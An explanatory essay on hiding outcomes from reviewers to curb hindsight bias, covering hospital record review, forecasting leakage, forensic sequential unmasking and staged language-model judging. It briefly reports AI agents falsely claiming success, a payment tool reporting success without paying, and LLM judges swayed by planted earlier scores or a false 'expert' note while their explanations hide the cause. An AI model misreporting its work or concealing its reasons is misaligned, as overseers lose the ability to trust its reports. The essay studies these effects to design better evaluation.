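A hospital can also train a program to predict the outcome from redacted records, then calculate its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) on records not used in training. A program can pick up patterns that a human reader wouldn't notice, and it can check thousands of records with little effort. In Advani's study of false success by AI agents, the classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.924 without the closing message, so hiding that message removed very little of the evidence.

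Paleka and colleagues used this kind of test on forecasting questions. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions without news articles or other evidence. It got up to 80% right on a set of four-option questions written from news stories, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting websites, where guessing would get 50%, it got only 55% and 59%. The model was too old to have learned the answers, so the wording of the news-based questions must have revealed many of them.

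The redaction itself can add a clue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnoses in the summaries with a placeholder, a classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, because the placeholder showed where a diagnosis had been. Deleting the words instead didn't cause this problem.

A low score doesn't prove that a record is safe, because a better program or an experienced doctor might still recognise the outcome. Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 deaths and 100 survivors in the test set, a program that had learned nothing would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58.

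### When a correct guess isn't leakage

A good judge should be able to predict some outcomes, because poor decisions lead to bad results more often. Suppose half of all decisions are good, and a reviewer recognises every good one. The reviewer guesses success for the good decisions and failure for the poor ones. The table shows how these guesses would score if no outcomes had leaked.

| Success rate of good / poor decisions | Bang's index, successes | Bang's index, failures | AUROC |
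|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 60% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 95% / 20% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

An AUROC of 0.88 would be alarming in the first situation, but a perfect judge would achieve the same score in the second. The patient's condition can also make the outcome predictable. A reviewer may correctly guess that a very frail patient died, even if every decision was sound and the redaction was perfect.

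The hospital therefore needs a baseline. It can train one classifier on information that was certainly available when the decision was made and another on the full redacted record. If the second predicts deaths much better, the extra text may be leaking the outcome. In Zhu's study, a classifier identified the diagnosis 36.8% of the time from the patient's main complaint and 55.9% of the time from the history in the discharge summary. As with the language models, some of that difference may come from details the doctors already knew when the patient arrived.

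Asking reviewers to explain their guesses about the outcome can also help separate leaks, such as notes that stop suddenly, from judgments of the decision, such as that the doctor ignored a dangerous symptom. Trials have a similar difficulty, because assessors may guess the treatment correctly from a side effect or from the patient's improvement. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* describes a trial in which patients were asked why they thought they had received the real or the sham treatment.

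The clearest test uses outcomes decided by chance. In Nakayashiki's experiment on the lessons agents write, the researcher chose whether each tool worked or failed after the agent selected it. If each choice succeeds and fails equally often, nothing that happened before the result can predict it. A judge that guesses the outcome better than chance from the redacted runs must be using information that leaked through the redaction.

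### Remedies and their limits

**Mixing in cases with good outcomes.** A hospital that wants to review 100 deaths can add 100 similar patients who survived, so that reviewers can't assume every patient died. The survivors need to have been about as ill as the patients who died, or reviewers could guess the outcome from their condition. Forecasting researchers have tried something similar by altering news-based questions so that the answer becomes no. Paleka and colleagues found that the altered questions were often still too specific for anyone to have asked them in advance.

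**Cutting the record at the decision** removes later tests, retries and complications. This works better than masking only the obvious labels. Liu and colleagues masked only those labels in their whole-run test, and the last observation often still showed how the run had ended. But a cut can't fix an account of the early events that someone wrote later. The hospital should use notes written before the decision and check their dates, which can be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues found a web page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

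**Rewriting to a fixed format.** Putting every case into the same short form evens out differences in length and tone, but it doesn't remove hindsight from the facts. In Zhu's study, a language model wrote the summaries from later notes, and a filter rejected the 34.6% that stated the diagnosis. Nearly half of those that passed still contained a word associated with a diagnosis. By contrast, when the same model rewrote the information recorded on arrival, the guesses became only 1.5 percentage points more accurate. The person or model rewriting a case should therefore receive only the shortened record.

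**Inventing outcomes.** Researchers can tell half the reviewers that a case ended well and half that it ended badly, whatever really happened. If the reviewers believe this, the real outcome can't explain differences in ratings between cases. But averaging the two sets of ratings doesn't produce a blinded rating. In Plaum's abdominal pain case, approval of the care averaged 66% across the two endings, compared with 84% when the outcome was hidden. Invented endings can also contradict the record, and deceiving reviewers would be hard to justify in a hearing that could end a doctor's career.

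**Judging before the outcome exists** is the strongest protection, because neither the record nor a colleague can reveal a result that nobody knows. But it can't help a hospital that is reviewing past care. For a language model, it is enough that the event happened after training and that the model can't look it up. *WorldReasoner* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule that excludes any question already open before the model's cutoff. Developers could instead train a model only on old text, as in *Time Machine GPT* (2024), but Zhang and Stadie point out that such a model would be too outdated to stand in for a current one.

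The forecasting questions in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) close at least 19 months after the models' stated cutoffs, which makes leakage from training unlikely. But waiting for new events means that developers may have replaced the models by the time the answers are known.

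## What blinding costs, and designs that reveal outcomes in stages

When a hospital hides an outcome from a reviewer, the reviewer can't learn from it, even when it is good evidence about the decision. Hiding it also takes work, can delay a project, and may leave a fault undiscovered. Researchers have measured few of these drawbacks.

| What people judge blind | Main cost | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
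| Plan for a study | Authors wait before collecting data | 70 days on average at the *Journal of Development Economics* |
| Finished paper without its results | Reviewers can't check the analysis until later | No figure found |
| Medical care | Someone has to edit each record | No figure found |
| One step in an agent's run | The judge can't see what the step led to | About 4 percentage points fewer tasks completed after training |
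| Research idea | Someone has to carry out the idea to check the judge | 103 hours per idea on average |

Editing a medical record to hide the outcome takes the same time however many people then read it. Suppose editing takes 30 minutes and each review takes 20. Blinding then raises the total from 20 minutes to 50 with one reviewer, and from 120 to 150 with six. A hospital that already uses several reviewers to get a reliable rating therefore adds relatively little work by blinding them. For an AI agent's run, a program can cut the log at any step with almost no work.

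Hiding information can save time. Thompson (2018) interviewed 56 directors and section heads of forensic laboratories for *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*. Some laboratories got through more cases in certain disciplines after they started limiting what examiners saw, because the examiners no longer studied irrelevant details. Thompson gives no figures for the gain.

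Blinding can make gaps in a medical record worse. Reviewers in *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* excluded 52 of 352 cases because the records were missing or incomplete. In an incomplete record, a letter written weeks after a decision may be the only place where the doctor explained it, and cutting the record off at the decision removes that letter.

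Some faults show up only in the outcome. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the dose it displays, a blinded reviewer will correctly approve the doctor's prescription, and nobody will check the pump. An agent's payment tool may report success without paying anyone. An organisation therefore has to keep investigating bad outcomes even if it hides them from the people who rate decisions.

### When hiding the outcome pays

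A simple model illustrates how the evidence lost through blinding compares with the harm from giving an outcome too much weight. Its numbers don't come from data.

Suppose a judge wants to estimate how good a decision was. Reading the file gives an estimate with error variance a, meaning that its average squared error is a. The outcome gives a second estimate with noise variance b, which is usually larger because of luck. The judge gives the outcome a weight of w and the reading a weight of 1 − w:

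Error = (1 − w)²a + w²b

A blinded judge has w = 0 and an error of a. The error is smallest when the weight is:

Best w = a / (a + b)

Blinding wins when the error with the outcome is greater than a. Rearranging (1 − w)²a + w²b > a gives:

w > 2a / (a + b)

So seeing the outcome does more good than harm unless the judge gives it more than twice the best weight. If a = 1 and b = 9, the best weight is 0.1, and blinding is better when the judge would give the outcome a weight above 0.2.

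| Weight on the outcome | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 (best) | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 |

With these numbers, a judge who gives the outcome the best weight reduces the error by only 10%, while one who gives it three times that weight increases the error by 30%.

The answer changes when there are many outcomes. Suppose a hospital is judging a rule for sending patients home, rather than a single decision, and nine patients have gone home under it. The average of nine independent outcomes has a noise variance of 9 / 9 = 1, the same as the reading. The best weight is then 0.5, and blinding doesn't make the judgment more accurate at any weight below 1. So it makes sense to hide the outcome of one case from a reviewer and still check the reviewer's standards against hundreds of outcomes.

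Better reviewing makes a single outcome less useful. If six reviewers make independent errors, averaging their readings lowers the error variance a from 1 to about 0.17. The best weight to give the outcome then falls to about 0.02, and blinding is more accurate than any weight above 0.04. A weight of 0.1, which was ideal for one reviewer, would now make the judgment worse than blinding would.

The model assumes that the errors in the reading and the outcome are independent, that neither is biased, and that the judge knows nothing else about the decision. None of this is likely to be exactly true:

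- **Independence.** A patient may arrive so ill that the notes are chaotic and the patient dies. The reviewer then underrates the decision for the same reason that the outcome was bad. With a = 1 and b = 9, a correlation of one third between the two errors reduces the best weight to zero.
- **No bias.** Blinded reviewers can all be wrong in the same direction, like the experts who overrated AI-written research ideas. If the reading is too high by 1 on average, the blind error is 1 + 1² = 2. A judge who gives an unbiased outcome a weight of 0.3 now has an error of 1.79, so showing the outcome is better than hiding it.
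- **No prior information.** A reviewer may know how often similar decisions are sound. If that knowledge is as accurate as the reading, combining the two lowers a from 1 to 0.5, and blinding wins above a weight of about 0.11 instead of 0.2.

Nobody knows what weight real reviewers give to outcomes on this scale. Van Sassen and colleagues found that supervisors' marks differed by about one point out of ten between good and bad outcomes, but to convert that difference into a weight, we would need to know how much a single outcome should change the mark. A hospital could learn more by recording each reviewer's rating before and after revealing the outcome.

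### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed a way of withholding information until an examiner needs it. To decide whether a crime-scene fingerprint belongs to a suspect, an examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print. Seeing it can bias the examiner, much as knowing an outcome can, because the examiner may then start to find matching details in a blurred crime-scene print.

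This contributed to the FBI's mistake after the Madrid train bombings, when its examiners wrongly matched a crime-scene print to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the first examiner marked seven points on the crime-scene print and later reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. The examiners who checked the identification already knew their colleague's conclusion, according to *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022). *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly in response to this error.

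A 2008 letter on DNA evidence proposed *Sequential Unmasking*, in which examiners analyse and document the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's. They can then revise their analysis freely, provided they record every change.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive, because recording a biased change makes it easier to notice but doesn't undo it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits what examiners can change after they see the suspect's sample. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not delete any.

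Examiners could also record how confident they are in each part of the first analysis. Revising a tentative judgment is then easy to justify, while changing a confident one might need review by a second examiner who hasn't seen the suspect's sample. If much of the first analysis is tentative, several examiners could analyse the evidence separately and agree on an interpretation before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

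These rules suit comparisons of fingerprints or handwriting, but a pathologist or a digital investigator may have no suspect's sample to compare. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the approach to other kinds of expert decision, because the order in which people see information can change their conclusions. LSU-E orders information by how strongly it could bias the examiner, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the task.

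Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet. They rated common kinds of information from 1 to 5, where a higher number means a stronger reason to delay or withhold it.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared directly | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A colleague's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
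| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A fingerprint examiner should start with the crime-scene sample, see the suspect's sample later, and never hear about a confession. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* advises forensic pathologists to examine the body before looking at other information about the case. In a review of a medical decision, the patient's death is an objective fact, but it is strongly biasing and often nearly irrelevant to whether the decision was sound. By these criteria, the reviewer should learn of it last, if they need it at all.

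### Whether the order changes conclusions

Ulery and colleagues gave 170 fingerprint examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The examiners had to mark the minutiae (the points where a ridge ends or splits) on the crime-scene print before the software showed them the other print. The researchers then recorded what the examiners changed after seeing the second print.

| Examiner's conclusion | Comparisons | Share with minutiae added or deleted | Minutiae added, as a share of those first marked |
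|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Correct exclusion | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| False identification | 1 | 100% | 76.5% |

In the false identification, the examiner deleted 16 of the 17 original minutiae, moved the other one and added 13 new ones. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none identified it as a match.

This error would have stood out in the log, but a rule that flagged every change would also have flagged about 1,530 correct identifications. Allowing additions but not deletions wouldn't have prevented the error, because the false match was based almost entirely on minutiae the examiner had added. A limit on the number of additions might have worked, though a limit chosen to catch one known error could miss others.

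Many of the changes were probably improvements. When the two prints came from the same finger but the examiner couldn't reach a conclusion, the examiner still added 14.4% more minutiae, compared with 5.1% when the prints came from different sources. Seeing the matching print seems to have helped examiners notice real details. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most were reasonable, but occasionally found features that nobody could have detected without the second print.

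Examiners also identified 26% of the matching pairs in which they had first judged the crime-scene print good enough only to rule someone out. Holding them to their first judgment would have lost these correct identifications. Showing them the second print later let them use it and left a record of what they had thought before seeing it.

The study can't show that this order leads to more accurate conclusions, because every examiner followed it. There is better evidence for the problem the order is meant to solve. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Thompson describes an experiment in which 46 bloodstain analysts interpreted 12 laboratory-made patterns. Information from the investigation and from other scientific tests influenced their conclusions, but a colleague's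 opinion did not.

Direct tests of the remedy are rarer. *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures* (Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues, 2019) noted that handwriting examiners had discussed showing signatures one after another but that nobody had tested it.

A rival method mixes the suspect's print with "fillers" known to come from other people. An examiner who matches a filler has clearly made a mistake, so a laboratory can measure its error rate. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* tested the method with mock examiners and found that fillers substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects. But neither this method nor the standard one was better overall, and the paper suggested changes to make the filler method more useful for clearing suspects.

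### Examiners' objections

Some examiners object that they need to know about the case. A handwriting expert may need to know how old a document is, and someone has to talk to the police to decide which tests to run. Thompson proposes that a case manager learn everything about the case and give each examiner only what a particular test requires. This works only if people agree on what a test requires, and Thompson found that forensic scientists often didn't.

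Some bloodstain analysts thought their job was to infer from a stain alone how it formed, while others thought it was to reconstruct the crime using witness statements and the pathologist's report. Thompson recommends keeping the two conclusions separate, so that an analyst can reach both without hiding how much the reconstruction depends on other evidence. New Zealand's main forensic laboratory successfully tried out a procedure based partly on this work.

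Linear sequential unmasking requires only that examiners analyze the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. They can return to the crime-scene print afterward, within the laboratory's limits on changing that analysis. This addresses another objection, that a fixed order hinders good comparison because examiners need to look back and forth between the two prints.

The most practical objection is that laboratories can't make such procedures work. Thompson found that some laboratories were successfully using methods that others had dismissed as impractical. This shows that the methods can work, but the laboratories that adopted them may have had more staff or simpler cases. In a survey of American laboratory directors, most recognised the problem but disagreed about the solution, and most of their laboratories had not adopted these procedures. Only 174 of 488 directors replied, and those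 who worried about bias may have been more likely to reply.

### A two-pass review

A hospital can apply the same idea to outcomes. Suppose a psychiatrist lets a patient go home, and the patient later kills someone. In a two-pass review, the same reviewer would judge the case first without the ending and then with it. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors versions of a case that ended in homicide, suicide or no harm. The case was based on a real homicide investigation.

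In the first pass, the record stops at the decision to send the patient home. The reviewer rates the decision, states their confidence in the rating, lists the facts that mattered most and estimates the chance of serious harm. The computer then locks these answers. Before seeing the outcome, the reviewer also guesses it, so that the hospital can check whether information about it leaked.

The hospital then reveals the outcome, and the reviewer rates again whether the decision was sound given what the psychiatrist knew. A reviewer who changes the rating has to give a reason. The reviewer may have overlooked a fact in the record, learned something new about what the psychiatrist knew, or weighed the same facts differently.

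If the reviewer says that the first pass missed a threat in the nurses' notes, a second reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can check this by reading the shortened record and rating the importance of several facts, including the threat. The other facts are included so that the second reviewer can't tell which one is in question. If the second reviewer also thinks the threat should have changed the decision, the hospital has a good reason to correct the first rating.

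The hospital has to lock the first rating because people misremember what they expected. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants who had learned the outcome remembered their expectations as an average of 7.2 points closer to it than they had been. But their ratings of how foreseeable the outcome was fell by 12.6 points. Hindsight bias would have raised those ratings, so a change between two ratings isn't always hindsight bias.

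Some of the change may come from reading the case twice. To measure this, the hospital could have reviewers rate a random sample of cases a second time before they learn the outcome. Suppose the average changes on a five-point scale were as follows.

| What reviewers learned before the second rating | Average change |
|---|---|
| The outcome was good | +0.2 |
| The outcome was bad | −0.6 |
| Nothing | −0.1 |

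Compared with learning nothing, learning of a good outcome raised the rating by 0.3 and learning of a bad one lowered it by 0.5. If individual changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1, the hospital would need about 63 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5.

This difference measures how much reviewers responded to the outcome, but some of that response may be reasonable. The difference may also understate the outcome's effect on reviewers who see it from the start, because people may repeat their first answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did.

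The two ratings are easy to misuse. If a hospital treated every change in rating as a sign of bias, reviewers would stop admitting that they had missed something. If it averaged the ratings, it would bring back half the effect of the outcome. A lawyer or manager could also choose whichever rating suited their case. The hospital should decide in advance to judge the psychiatrist by the first rating, unless a blinded second reviewer confirms an oversight. It can use the second rating to look for ways to prevent similar deaths.

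*Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* points out that incomplete notes can hide preventable harm. Revealing the outcome late doesn't help with this problem.

A hospital can also use more than two stages. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes a test in which examiners saw a print revealed in 13 stages, starting with a small part, and made a decision at each stage. Reviewers could read a medical record one day at a time in the same way. This would show when most of them would have changed the treatment, which is more useful for training than a single verdict on the whole stay.

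### The same sequence for a language-model judge

A developer can give each stage to a fresh copy of a language model, so the copy that sees the outcome doesn't have to know the earlier rating. This matters because earlier ratings influence models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, they described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4, the pass mark.

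Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt contained this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test with real messages, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another model's mistakes when it didn't see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did. The prompts also mentioned an earlier attempt, so the score or label may not have caused the whole effect. Newer models may be less affected.

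Warning GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier rating removed the average loss of accuracy in sorting messages but didn't reduce the shift in scores on a text summary. The warning also made each call about 6% longer. Leaving out the earlier rating avoids the problem without making calls longer.

For an agent that chose between two tools, the sequence could work like this:

1. One copy reads the run up to the choice, rates the decision and estimates the chance of success. A program stores the answers.
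2. Another copy reads the same text with the outcome added and answers the same questions, without seeing the first copy's answers.
3. If the second copy names a fact that the first overlooked, a third copy reads the shortened run and checks that fact, without seeing the outcome or either rating.

The developer should repeat the first two steps several times, because a model's answers can vary. If single ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.045. Chance could then easily produce a gap of 0.05, but not one of 0.2.

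Each case also needs its own session, because a judge that keeps notes on earlier cases could be influenced by their outcomes even if it is blind to the present one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes of other cases affected a model's decisions, and that the facts of those cases pushed its decisions in the opposite direction.

The third step is needed because a model's explanation may leave out what changed its rating. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving a text's date or author shifted models' verdicts, but the models' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. A judge that has seen a failure could similarly criticise the agent's reasoning without mentioning the failure.

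Letting the judge investigate may not be enough either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an agent had moved 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but its score still fell from 0.99 to 0.70 when a false note from an "expert" reported a problem. This is a single example, and unlike the note, a real outcome is true and may be relevant.

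These experiments support using fresh sessions and withholding earlier ratings, but none tested the whole sequence on agents' decisions or showed how much seeing a true outcome changes a judge's rating. Nobody seems to have tested whether the third copy can recognise a real oversight without also approving plausible excuses. A developer could test this by planting a warning sign in only some of the runs.
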